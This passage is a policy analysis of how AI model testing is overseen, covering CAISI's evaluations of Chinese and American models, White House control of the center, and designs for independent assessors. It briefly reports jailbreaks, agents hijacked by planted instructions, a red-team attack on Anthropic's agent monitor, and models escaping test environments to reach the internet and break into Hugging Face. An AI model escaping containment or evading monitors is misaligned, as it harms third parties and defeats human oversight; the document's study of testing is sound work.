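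EU courts look for a "manifest error" in technical findings and check that the regulator considered all the relevant evidence. This review can be quite detailed. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification of some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer, because the expert committee had mishandled the density of the particles in a key rat study. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025, though it thought the General Court had gone too far into the science. Under the AI Act, judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

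Courts are much better placed to review a decision to block a model than a decision to clear one. A blocked company can sue, but since 1985 American courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. They also seldom review reports that have no legal force. Tobacco interests sued over a 1993 Environmental Protection Agency report that linked second-hand smoke to cancer. They won before a trial judge, but lost on appeal in 2002 because the report was not legally binding. A foreign developer would probably face the same problem if it sued over a CAISI evaluation. The main export control law also exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review, so Anthropic would probably have had a weak case in June.

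### Repeating the tests

Peer reviewers and judges mostly work from what a regulator has written down. Somebody usually has to rerun the test to find a wrong setting or a software fault. The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises that show how this might work, although they were meant to improve methods, not to check any one institute's findings.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each of the ten member institutes did.

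| Exercise | Subject | Led and ran tests | Others recorded as running tests | No recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot with three benchmarks | US, UK, Singapore | None named | Other members not named |
| February 2025 | Ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia | France, South Korea, Canada, Kenya, EU AI Office, US |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, cybersecurity | Singapore, UK | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office | Japan, Canada, Kenya |

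The US did not take part in the third exercise. In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud and phishing for the third, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. On this evidence, the Kenyan researchers could have objected that a task was unrealistic but could not have checked the score.

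Money does not fully explain the roles, since Canada's was similar to Kenya's. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that institutes may have chosen to divide the work this way, and that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Three researchers coded the roles and settled disagreements by discussion, so there is no measure of how often they initially disagreed.

The exercises exposed a weakness in automatic scoring. In the second, Singapore tested two models with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The automatic scorer disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. In the third, the disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model did the scoring, and was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that tested only in English could easily have missed this weakness.

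The first two exercises used models that anyone can download, which makes a finding much easier to check. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The two institutes worked together, so neither independently confirmed the other's finding. But outsiders could also run the model without the developer's permission, which they would have needed for an unreleased American model. In a letter, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, described a researcher's report in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

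### The evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of Chinese and American models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, including how closely they followed the Communist Party's talking points. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center tested three DeepSeek models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, using 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were private ones the center had built with universities and other agencies.

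The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

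Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The report was more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes its warnings that the results were preliminary, that the measurements had known limitations, and that including a model did not imply it was better than another.

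Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a supporter who thought the results confirmed old warnings about Chinese models. Critics included Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, who called the institute's report a political attack and objected that it had found no hidden malicious code or sign of data being sent to China. Its defenders could reply that it had not claimed to find either. An AI agent that strangers can easily hijack is a security problem even if nobody planted the weakness.

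Critics have a better argument about the choice of models. MeriTalk pointed out that CAISI had left out Grok, an American model with a record of producing misinformation and hateful language. CAISI also tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, without any filters a company might add to its own service. One of the OpenAI models, gpt-oss, is also free to download, which partly answers this objection.

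The headline finding on propaganda was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the underlying rates for one DeepSeek model on one set of questions. The model echoed these narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Its rate was therefore about double theirs in English and four to six times theirs in Chinese. For an American company using the model in English, the 5% figure would be more informative than the headline.

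Readers could work this out and correct other people's mistakes because CAISI had published its numbers. For example, MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more, but if the American model costs 35% less, DeepSeek's costs about 54% more.

CAISI's later reports are easier to check. In spring 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 and estimated that the Chinese frontier was about eight months behind the American one. CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set the model up properly. It also published its token limits and compared its scores with DeepSeek's.

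CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model was probably harder to hijack than other models available for download, and that none of the public attacks CAISI tried had succeeded. CAISI included this in its summary, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to discredit Chinese AI. But it disputed the developer's claims about the model's programming ability partly on the basis of a private benchmark, so readers can't check that result themselves.

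### The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) notes that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model could outdo nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. That was a reasonable precaution if the claim was true, but it meant most sceptics could not test it. The announcement was also good publicity for Anthropic, which was a reason to want a second opinion.

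UK AISI found that Mythos could complete the institute's simulated network attack, although nobody was defending the network. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that there had been a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, and that Mythos had arrived about seven months sooner than expected from earlier progress. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws.

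A model that finds unknown flaws gives attackers new targets, while one that only exploits known flaws mainly leaves defenders less time to patch them.

Figures that CAISI published a few weeks later, in the appendix to the GLM-5.2 report, fit the first half of Epoch AI's conclusion. The appendix includes Mythos Preview as a comparison. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The model receives a faulty version and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1%. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview, 70.5% to 65.6%.

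CAISI gives a margin of about one percentage point for each ExploitBench score, so chance can't plausibly explain a 16.5-point gap. The margins on the puzzles are nearly three points each, so a 4.9-point gap there could easily be luck. Neither result settles the second half of Epoch AI's question, because ExploitBench gives the model the location of the flaw.

A review like Epoch AI's can catch a claim that goes beyond the published evidence, but not results that a company has left out. It also can't confirm a list of newly found flaws that the company must keep secret until someone repairs them. CAISI had better access and tested Mythos Preview with some of its safeguards switched off. Outsiders can download and check ExploitBench, the test CAISI used, but they can't check CAISI's score because they can't get that version of the model.

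### CAISI in 2026

CAISI's position became less secure during the year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns as the center's director after four days, having realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over about a week later.

In May, CAISI's announcement of new testing agreements with AI companies disappeared from the government's website. White House officials had asked for its removal while they finished Executive Order 14409 on classified testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by the Hindustan Times.

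President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Within about a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary wanted security to count for more in testing. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group. OpenAI lobbied to protect the center.

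The halt was partial. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but contains a stock market figure from 17 July, so it must have come out later. The assessment of Kimi K3 followed. Both models are Chinese, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship. CAISI had published censorship results for an earlier Kimi model, which agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

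Fall resigned in July after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center temporarily. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The framework for classified testing had by then been complete for about three months, but the AP still said the center had stopped publishing its research.

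Critics quoted in an AP story on ABC News fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit its politics or the AI industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, since an independent center that everyone ignores doesn't protect the public very well, and according to Transformer, people the president listens to decided the June dispute over Fable and Mythos.

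UK AISI is also close to the head of government, but it publishes a great deal, including its own mistakes, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if politics affects its findings. CAISI has moved closer to the White House while publishing less, and its informal reporting line leaves few records to examine later. There is no public evidence that officials have changed a CAISI result, but under the present arrangement there might be none even if they had.

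### Questions from Congress

Legislators can ask who made a decision and why, which scientists and judges often can't. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from the president's own party, was among the first to raise questions. On 26 June he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the center had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models in its reports.

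The five senators who wrote about Fable and Mythos on 3 August, all Democrats, asked for the public standards behind such restrictions and the criteria that separate an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They also asked whether outside experts could help design the tests, and how a company could submit technical evidence or appeal. Ten days later, Khanna asked the Commerce Department why it had lost two directors, why CAISI could not publish its assessments, and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

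Khanna's letter describes both directors as ousted, but Fall officially resigned. More importantly, all six August signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel an answer. Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027 and can then issue subpoenas.

Auditors can look further into the records. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the Commerce Department's inspector general could check whether CAISI followed its own procedures or whether someone changed a draft. They would be less likely to notice a badly designed test. The audit of the US nuclear regulator's laboratory agreements had the same limit.

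### Secret tests

Executive Order 14409 makes all of these checks harder. The order, as published in the Federal Register, lets the government share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to officials. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that thought the National Security Agency had misjudged its model could complain but could not sue under the order. Peer review would be possible only among people with security clearances, and another country's institute could repeat a test only if the United States shared it.

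Even the general rules for testing are hard to get. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the unpublished testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

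Secrecy may also weaken the tests. UK AISI publicly disclosed the setup error in its cyber test. If the NSA found a similar error in its tests, other institutes using similar software might never hear of it. The Federation of American Scientists adds that developers can't tell whether the government applies its secret tests equally to all companies, so they have less reason to volunteer their models.

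Congress is the main outside check that still works, because some of its members can see classified material. The five senators asked for public answers, with a classified annex if necessary. But few members or staff could judge whether a cyber test gave the model enough attempts.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the classified tests and report to the NSA's director, who would still decide. These centers have cleared staff and don't depend on AI companies for money, so they could catch technical errors that Congress would miss. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a laboratory that found fault with the agency's benchmark would be criticising part of its own funder.

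## Which arrangements reduce the dependence, and what do they cost?

AI testers need funding and access to models, so every tester depends on someone. Proposals to make testers more independent mostly change whom they depend on. Governments could combine research and enforcement in one regulator, have a research institute advise a separate regulator, license private assessors, or fund a laboratory at arm's length.

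For now, the United States relies mainly on companies to arrange their own checks. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a one-page voluntary accord with the White House, an approach President Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). All four designs would give the public more control than this approach does.

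### Where to put the testers

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the government do both the testing and the enforcing. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. One federal team would test the models, and another would examine the companies' safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the largest banks. The government could learn from the tests that a model had crossed a danger threshold without the company responding, and from the examinations that the company had skipped a test it had promised to run.

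ARI would eventually let IVOs help check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but the government would always judge whether the framework is good enough. ARI expects the government to need this help because of the volume of work, not a lack of competence. That seems optimistic given CAISI's trouble with recruitment.

A regulator like this would depend less on the companies' methods and more on its own, since it would write new standards partly from the findings of its own examinations. One of ARI's safeguards, that new standards could never allow a lower level of safety than the previous ones, would stop companies from lobbying for laxer rules but could make the regulator even more dependent on its own methods. If it found that a test had been flagging harmless models, it would have to show that a replacement was equally safe, and the faulty test might be its main way of measuring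 safety.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, would keep CAISI out of regulation. He wants Congress to invest heavily in the center so it can supply methods to government and industry, while other officials license assessors and enforce the law. Scientists in such an institute could admit that a test was faulty without reopening decisions they had made themselves, and companies might speak to them more freely. But the regulator would depend on the institute's access to models, which companies give CAISI voluntarily. The regulator could also ignore the institute's advice, as the US workplace regulator did for decades with silica dust.

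*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on which work should stay in government. It compared nine auditing regimes, from aviation to company accounts, and found that public bodies tended to do more of the work where the possible harm was greater and less certain, the information more sensitive, the companies' claims more expensive to check, and the market more concentrated. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in critical AI tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could do most checks of governance and security, and tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs.

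They estimate that a public body in a country the size of the US might need hundreds of staff for this. They scaled the staff numbers of other regulators to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, which gave 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The wide range shows how rough the method is, as they acknowledge. They also did not measure how well any of the regimes worked, so the study is better evidence of what governments do than of what they should do.

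Licensed private assessors could spare governments much of this hiring. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark argued for "regulatory markets" of this kind well before the current bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose a licensed IVO, which would report every six months. King expects competition to attract experts from AI companies, insurers and safety institutes, and argues that no developer wants an assessor with a reputation for being slow or incompetent.

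But a developer might also like an assessor with a reputation for being lenient. Kalkar and colleagues point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one rating agency could go to another. The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency only if the regulator could recognize it, and for that the regulator would need its own technical staff.

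States are already trying out IVOs. California passed a law in September 2026 to designate them, though no company has to use one. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

A single private body would prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient one. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering such a body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organization that oversees American brokers. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that it would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and give AI companies and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. Days earlier Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. Participation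 would be voluntary at first, but later required for releasing a model in the US.

The companies would then have only one institution to influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI officials from the NSA and NIST, notes that public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. It also warns that the public members' conflicts of interest can change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

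The arm's-length option is a federally funded research and development center, which a university or non-profit typically runs for a government sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Department of Commerce. Such a center can pay more than the civil service. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most federal employees, and senior researchers five times as much or more. A prototype with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the proposal points to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

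Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up. Older ones have had problems with micromanagement, drift into work outside their original purpose, and sponsors that renewed contracts without properly considering alternatives.

The laboratory would depend less on AI companies for staff, but it would depend on the Commerce Department for money. The proposal would also give it two conflicting jobs: supporting exports of American AI and finding security flaws in American models. Publishing a serious flaw in a leading American model would make the laboratory's export work harder. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 over a similar conflict.

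### A disputed test

Suppose that official testers give an unreleased model ten attempts to break into a simulated company network, and it succeeds in three. Under the rules, the developer must add safeguards before release. The developer, which had planned to release the model in two weeks, objects that the testers accidentally left a password in a file, so the model never needed the skill the test was meant to measure.

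Disputes of this kind have already happened. Eastland and Cook report that Anthropic and OpenAI both called the government's interventions in June 2026 excessive for the safety issues officials had found.

In the table, the single regulator is based on ARI's blueprint, the institute on King's division of labour and the FRONTIER Act, the IVOs on Kalkar and colleagues' plan, and the laboratory on the Federation of American Scientists' plan for classified tests.

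| | Single regulator | Institute and regulator | Licensed IVOs | Arm's-length laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reruns the test | The regulator's own examiners | The institute | The original IVO, then a panel of IVOs that took no part in the first test | The same laboratory, or another cleared one if the government asks |
| Access | A legal right to examine the company | What the developer agrees to, unless the regulator can compel more | The parts of the record that bear on the dispute; an arbitrator rules on requests for more | The model, under confidentiality terms, plus saved logs and code |
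| Time limit | None for the rerun; 72 hours to ask a court to extend an emergency order | None for the rerun; a provisional emergency order lasts up to 45 days | None | None; the government has access for up to 30 days |
| Who decides | The regulator; a court rules on extending an emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce, then the courts, for an emergency order | The regulator or a court | The director of the NSA |

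None of these plans sets a deadline for the rerun, so it matters a great deal whether the developer can release the model in the meantime. ARI would halt development or deployment while a company and the regulator dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. If the same rule applied to a disputed test, the developer would have to wait even if the regulator had made the mistake. Without such a rule, the developer could release the model while the dispute continued.

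Under ARI's plan, the government would have a reason to act quickly, because emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless it asked a court for more time. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer could then ask for an expedited hearing and go to the federal courts in Washington. A break-in to an undefended practice network might not meet the standard for an emergency order under either plan, so the dispute could easily take a long time to resolve under the ordinary rules.

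The institute's scientists would find it easiest to admit the mistake with the password, because the decision would be someone else's. But if the developer had given them access to the model voluntarily, they would need it to do so again, and a developer that expected to lose would have a reason to delay.

Kalkar and colleagues give the most thought to the rerun. A reserve would fund the panel, and neither the companies nor the original assessors could block the use of that money. ARI proposes a weaker arrangement for the period when the government and an IVO would both test each model. The government would review any marked difference between the two results, even though one of them would be its own.

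The developer would have the most trouble raising the objection under the laboratory plan, because the tests are classified and it might never learn about the password. The Federation of American Scientists would require the laboratory to keep full logs and all versions of the code, so another cleared laboratory could find the mistake later. The laboratory could also report a result as "undetermined", which is more honest than forcing a yes or no, but the NSA's director would still have to decide what to do with the model.

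Rerunning the test need not take long. If the logs exist, someone can probably check within a day whether the model used the password. If it did, the testers can remove the file and try again. If the model would still succeed 30% of the time without the password, it would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so ten failures would strongly support the developer. One success in ten would settle very little, because the same model would get one success or none about 15% of the time. In 30 attempts, it would get three or fewer successes only about 1% of the time. The testers therefore need enough computing power for many attempts. They also need the same model version and token limit.

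### Access and money

A legal right of access would strengthen all four designs. Outside testers have learned a lot through voluntary access, but they have also missed important evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two cases of outsiders working inside a frontier developer. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which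 were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and want companies to give a specific reason whenever they refuse it. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator overrule a refusal. They would also let an assessor report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass a test by withholding information.

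The main drawback of broad access is the security risk. A body with early access to every leading lab's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Testers can also cause accidents. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Secure facilities and staff vetting reduce these risks, but small assessors may not be able to afford them.

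Pooled levies address a different problem, assessors' desire for repeat business. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, companies would pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose an assessor for each job and pay for completed work, whatever the result. A company could object to an assessor only for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

ARI would also pass the fees through a government fund, but the developer would still choose one of its assessors. An assessor hoping to be chosen again would have much the same reason to be lenient as if the developer paid it directly. Pooling the fees therefore does little good unless developers also lose the power to choose assessors.

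ARI would also cap the share of an IVO's revenue from any one developer. The cap could not be very strict while the law covered only a handful of companies, because an IVO with five clients and no other business would get 20% or more of its revenue from at least one of them.

A levy requires a new institution to collect the money and award the work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that assessors bid for each job by submitting detailed plans. They note that leading labs release new models about every two months on average, so a slow bidding process could use up much of the time available for testing. The institution could avoid some of the delay by approving assessors and agreeing on prices in advance.

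The proposals differ on whether industry money should pay for research on methods. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the levy on grants for reusable methods, and would keep the grant reviewers separate from the people who award assessment contracts. Under the proposal in the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies could pay for shared testing software, but no industry money could go to work on defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". This ban would protect better against dependence on companies, but taxpayers or donors would then have to pay for that work, and Congress has given CAISI little money so far.

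### Expertise and distance

Cooling-off periods, which stop people from moving straight between a company and its overseer, make it harder for a company to reward a lenient official with a job. ARI would restrict such moves and regularly rotate the teams that examine each company. Developers may want cooling-off periods too. Charnock and colleagues suggest putting them in contracts to stop assessors from taking one developer's secrets to another.

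But these periods could put off the people a regulator most needs. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Someone who planned to spend two years in government and then return to industry might not come if the law added a year without work. The regulator could pay people during that year, but each departure would cost it an extra year's salary.

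A regulator gives up less by keeping people away from particular cases. Kalkar and colleagues support barring people from evaluating a company if they or their close family own shares in it. A former OpenAI engineer who still held OpenAI shares could then test Google's models but not OpenAI's. The rule doesn't address friendships, shared assumptions or hopes of a future job, so it could supplement a short cooling-off period for senior officials but not fully replace it.

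Rotation has a similar drawback, because each new team has to learn the company's systems again, probably from the company's staff. A team that already knows the systems can investigate an incident faster, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment. Replacing a few people at a time would preserve most of the knowledge while still bringing in outsiders.

### Speed and a second opinion

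A second team is most useful when it uses different methods, since two tests that miss the same problems add little to each other. The proposals do more to add assessors than to add methods. ARI's mature system would give each developer two examinations in each area of risk, both based on the same federal standards. A marked difference between the results would prompt a review, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Even an honest IVO might decide that it was safest to copy the government's method. To counter this, the regulator could reward the second team for finding errors in the first team's work.

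The Federation of American Scientists' estimate for its classified tests, roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, gives some idea of what an additional team would cost. Even after the first year, the annual cost would be two to five times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. A team that checked only disputed results and a random sample of the others would cost less.

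The federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time. Two teams could save some of that time by working in parallel, though the developer would then have to support both at once.

When to get the second opinion depends on the decision. If a test finds an urgent danger, the regulator can restrict the model first and review the evidence afterwards, as both ARI and the FRONTIER Act would allow. If the restriction turns out to be a mistake, it may cost the developer a few weeks of sales. It makes more sense to get the second opinion before a model is released, because a mistaken clearance can be impossible to undo, especially if the developer lets people download the model.

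### Tests that have to stay secret

A duty to publish would help outsiders find faults in a regulator's methods, but it could help companies train for the tests and help attackers bypass safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. The assessors would say whether the removals affected their conclusions.

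Kalkar and colleagues propose telling the public less. The company and the body that oversees IVOs would get the full report. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations, plus findings combined from many evaluations. This would protect secrets well, but outsiders could not tell from the statement whether the test was any good. A regulator that wanted outsiders' criticism would have to release more, and would need staff to edit the reports and answer companies' objections.

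Expiry dates would make the regulator reconsider a test even if nobody outside had noticed a problem. The regulator would have to show that an official test still works, rather than critics having to show that it no longer does. Kalkar and colleagues want assessors to revise or retire methods when new evidence reveals their limits, but they leave open how often this should happen. ARI's whole regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which is far too long for a test of a frontier model. One year might be a reasonable starting point for a cyber test, with an earlier review if several models got full marks.

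Replacing tests costs money and makes it harder for companies to plan. It also breaks the series of results that regulators use to follow progress, unless they run the old and new tests side by side for a while. If a test expired before its replacement was ready, the regulator could keep using it to trigger extra safeguards but stop accepting a low score as evidence that a model is safe.

Once a test has expired, there is less reason to keep it secret. The regulator could publish the tasks, the code and the past scores, leaving out anything that would still help an attacker or give away questions in the new test. If outsiders then found a serious flaw, the regulator could recheck models still in use and avoid repeating the mistake in the next test.
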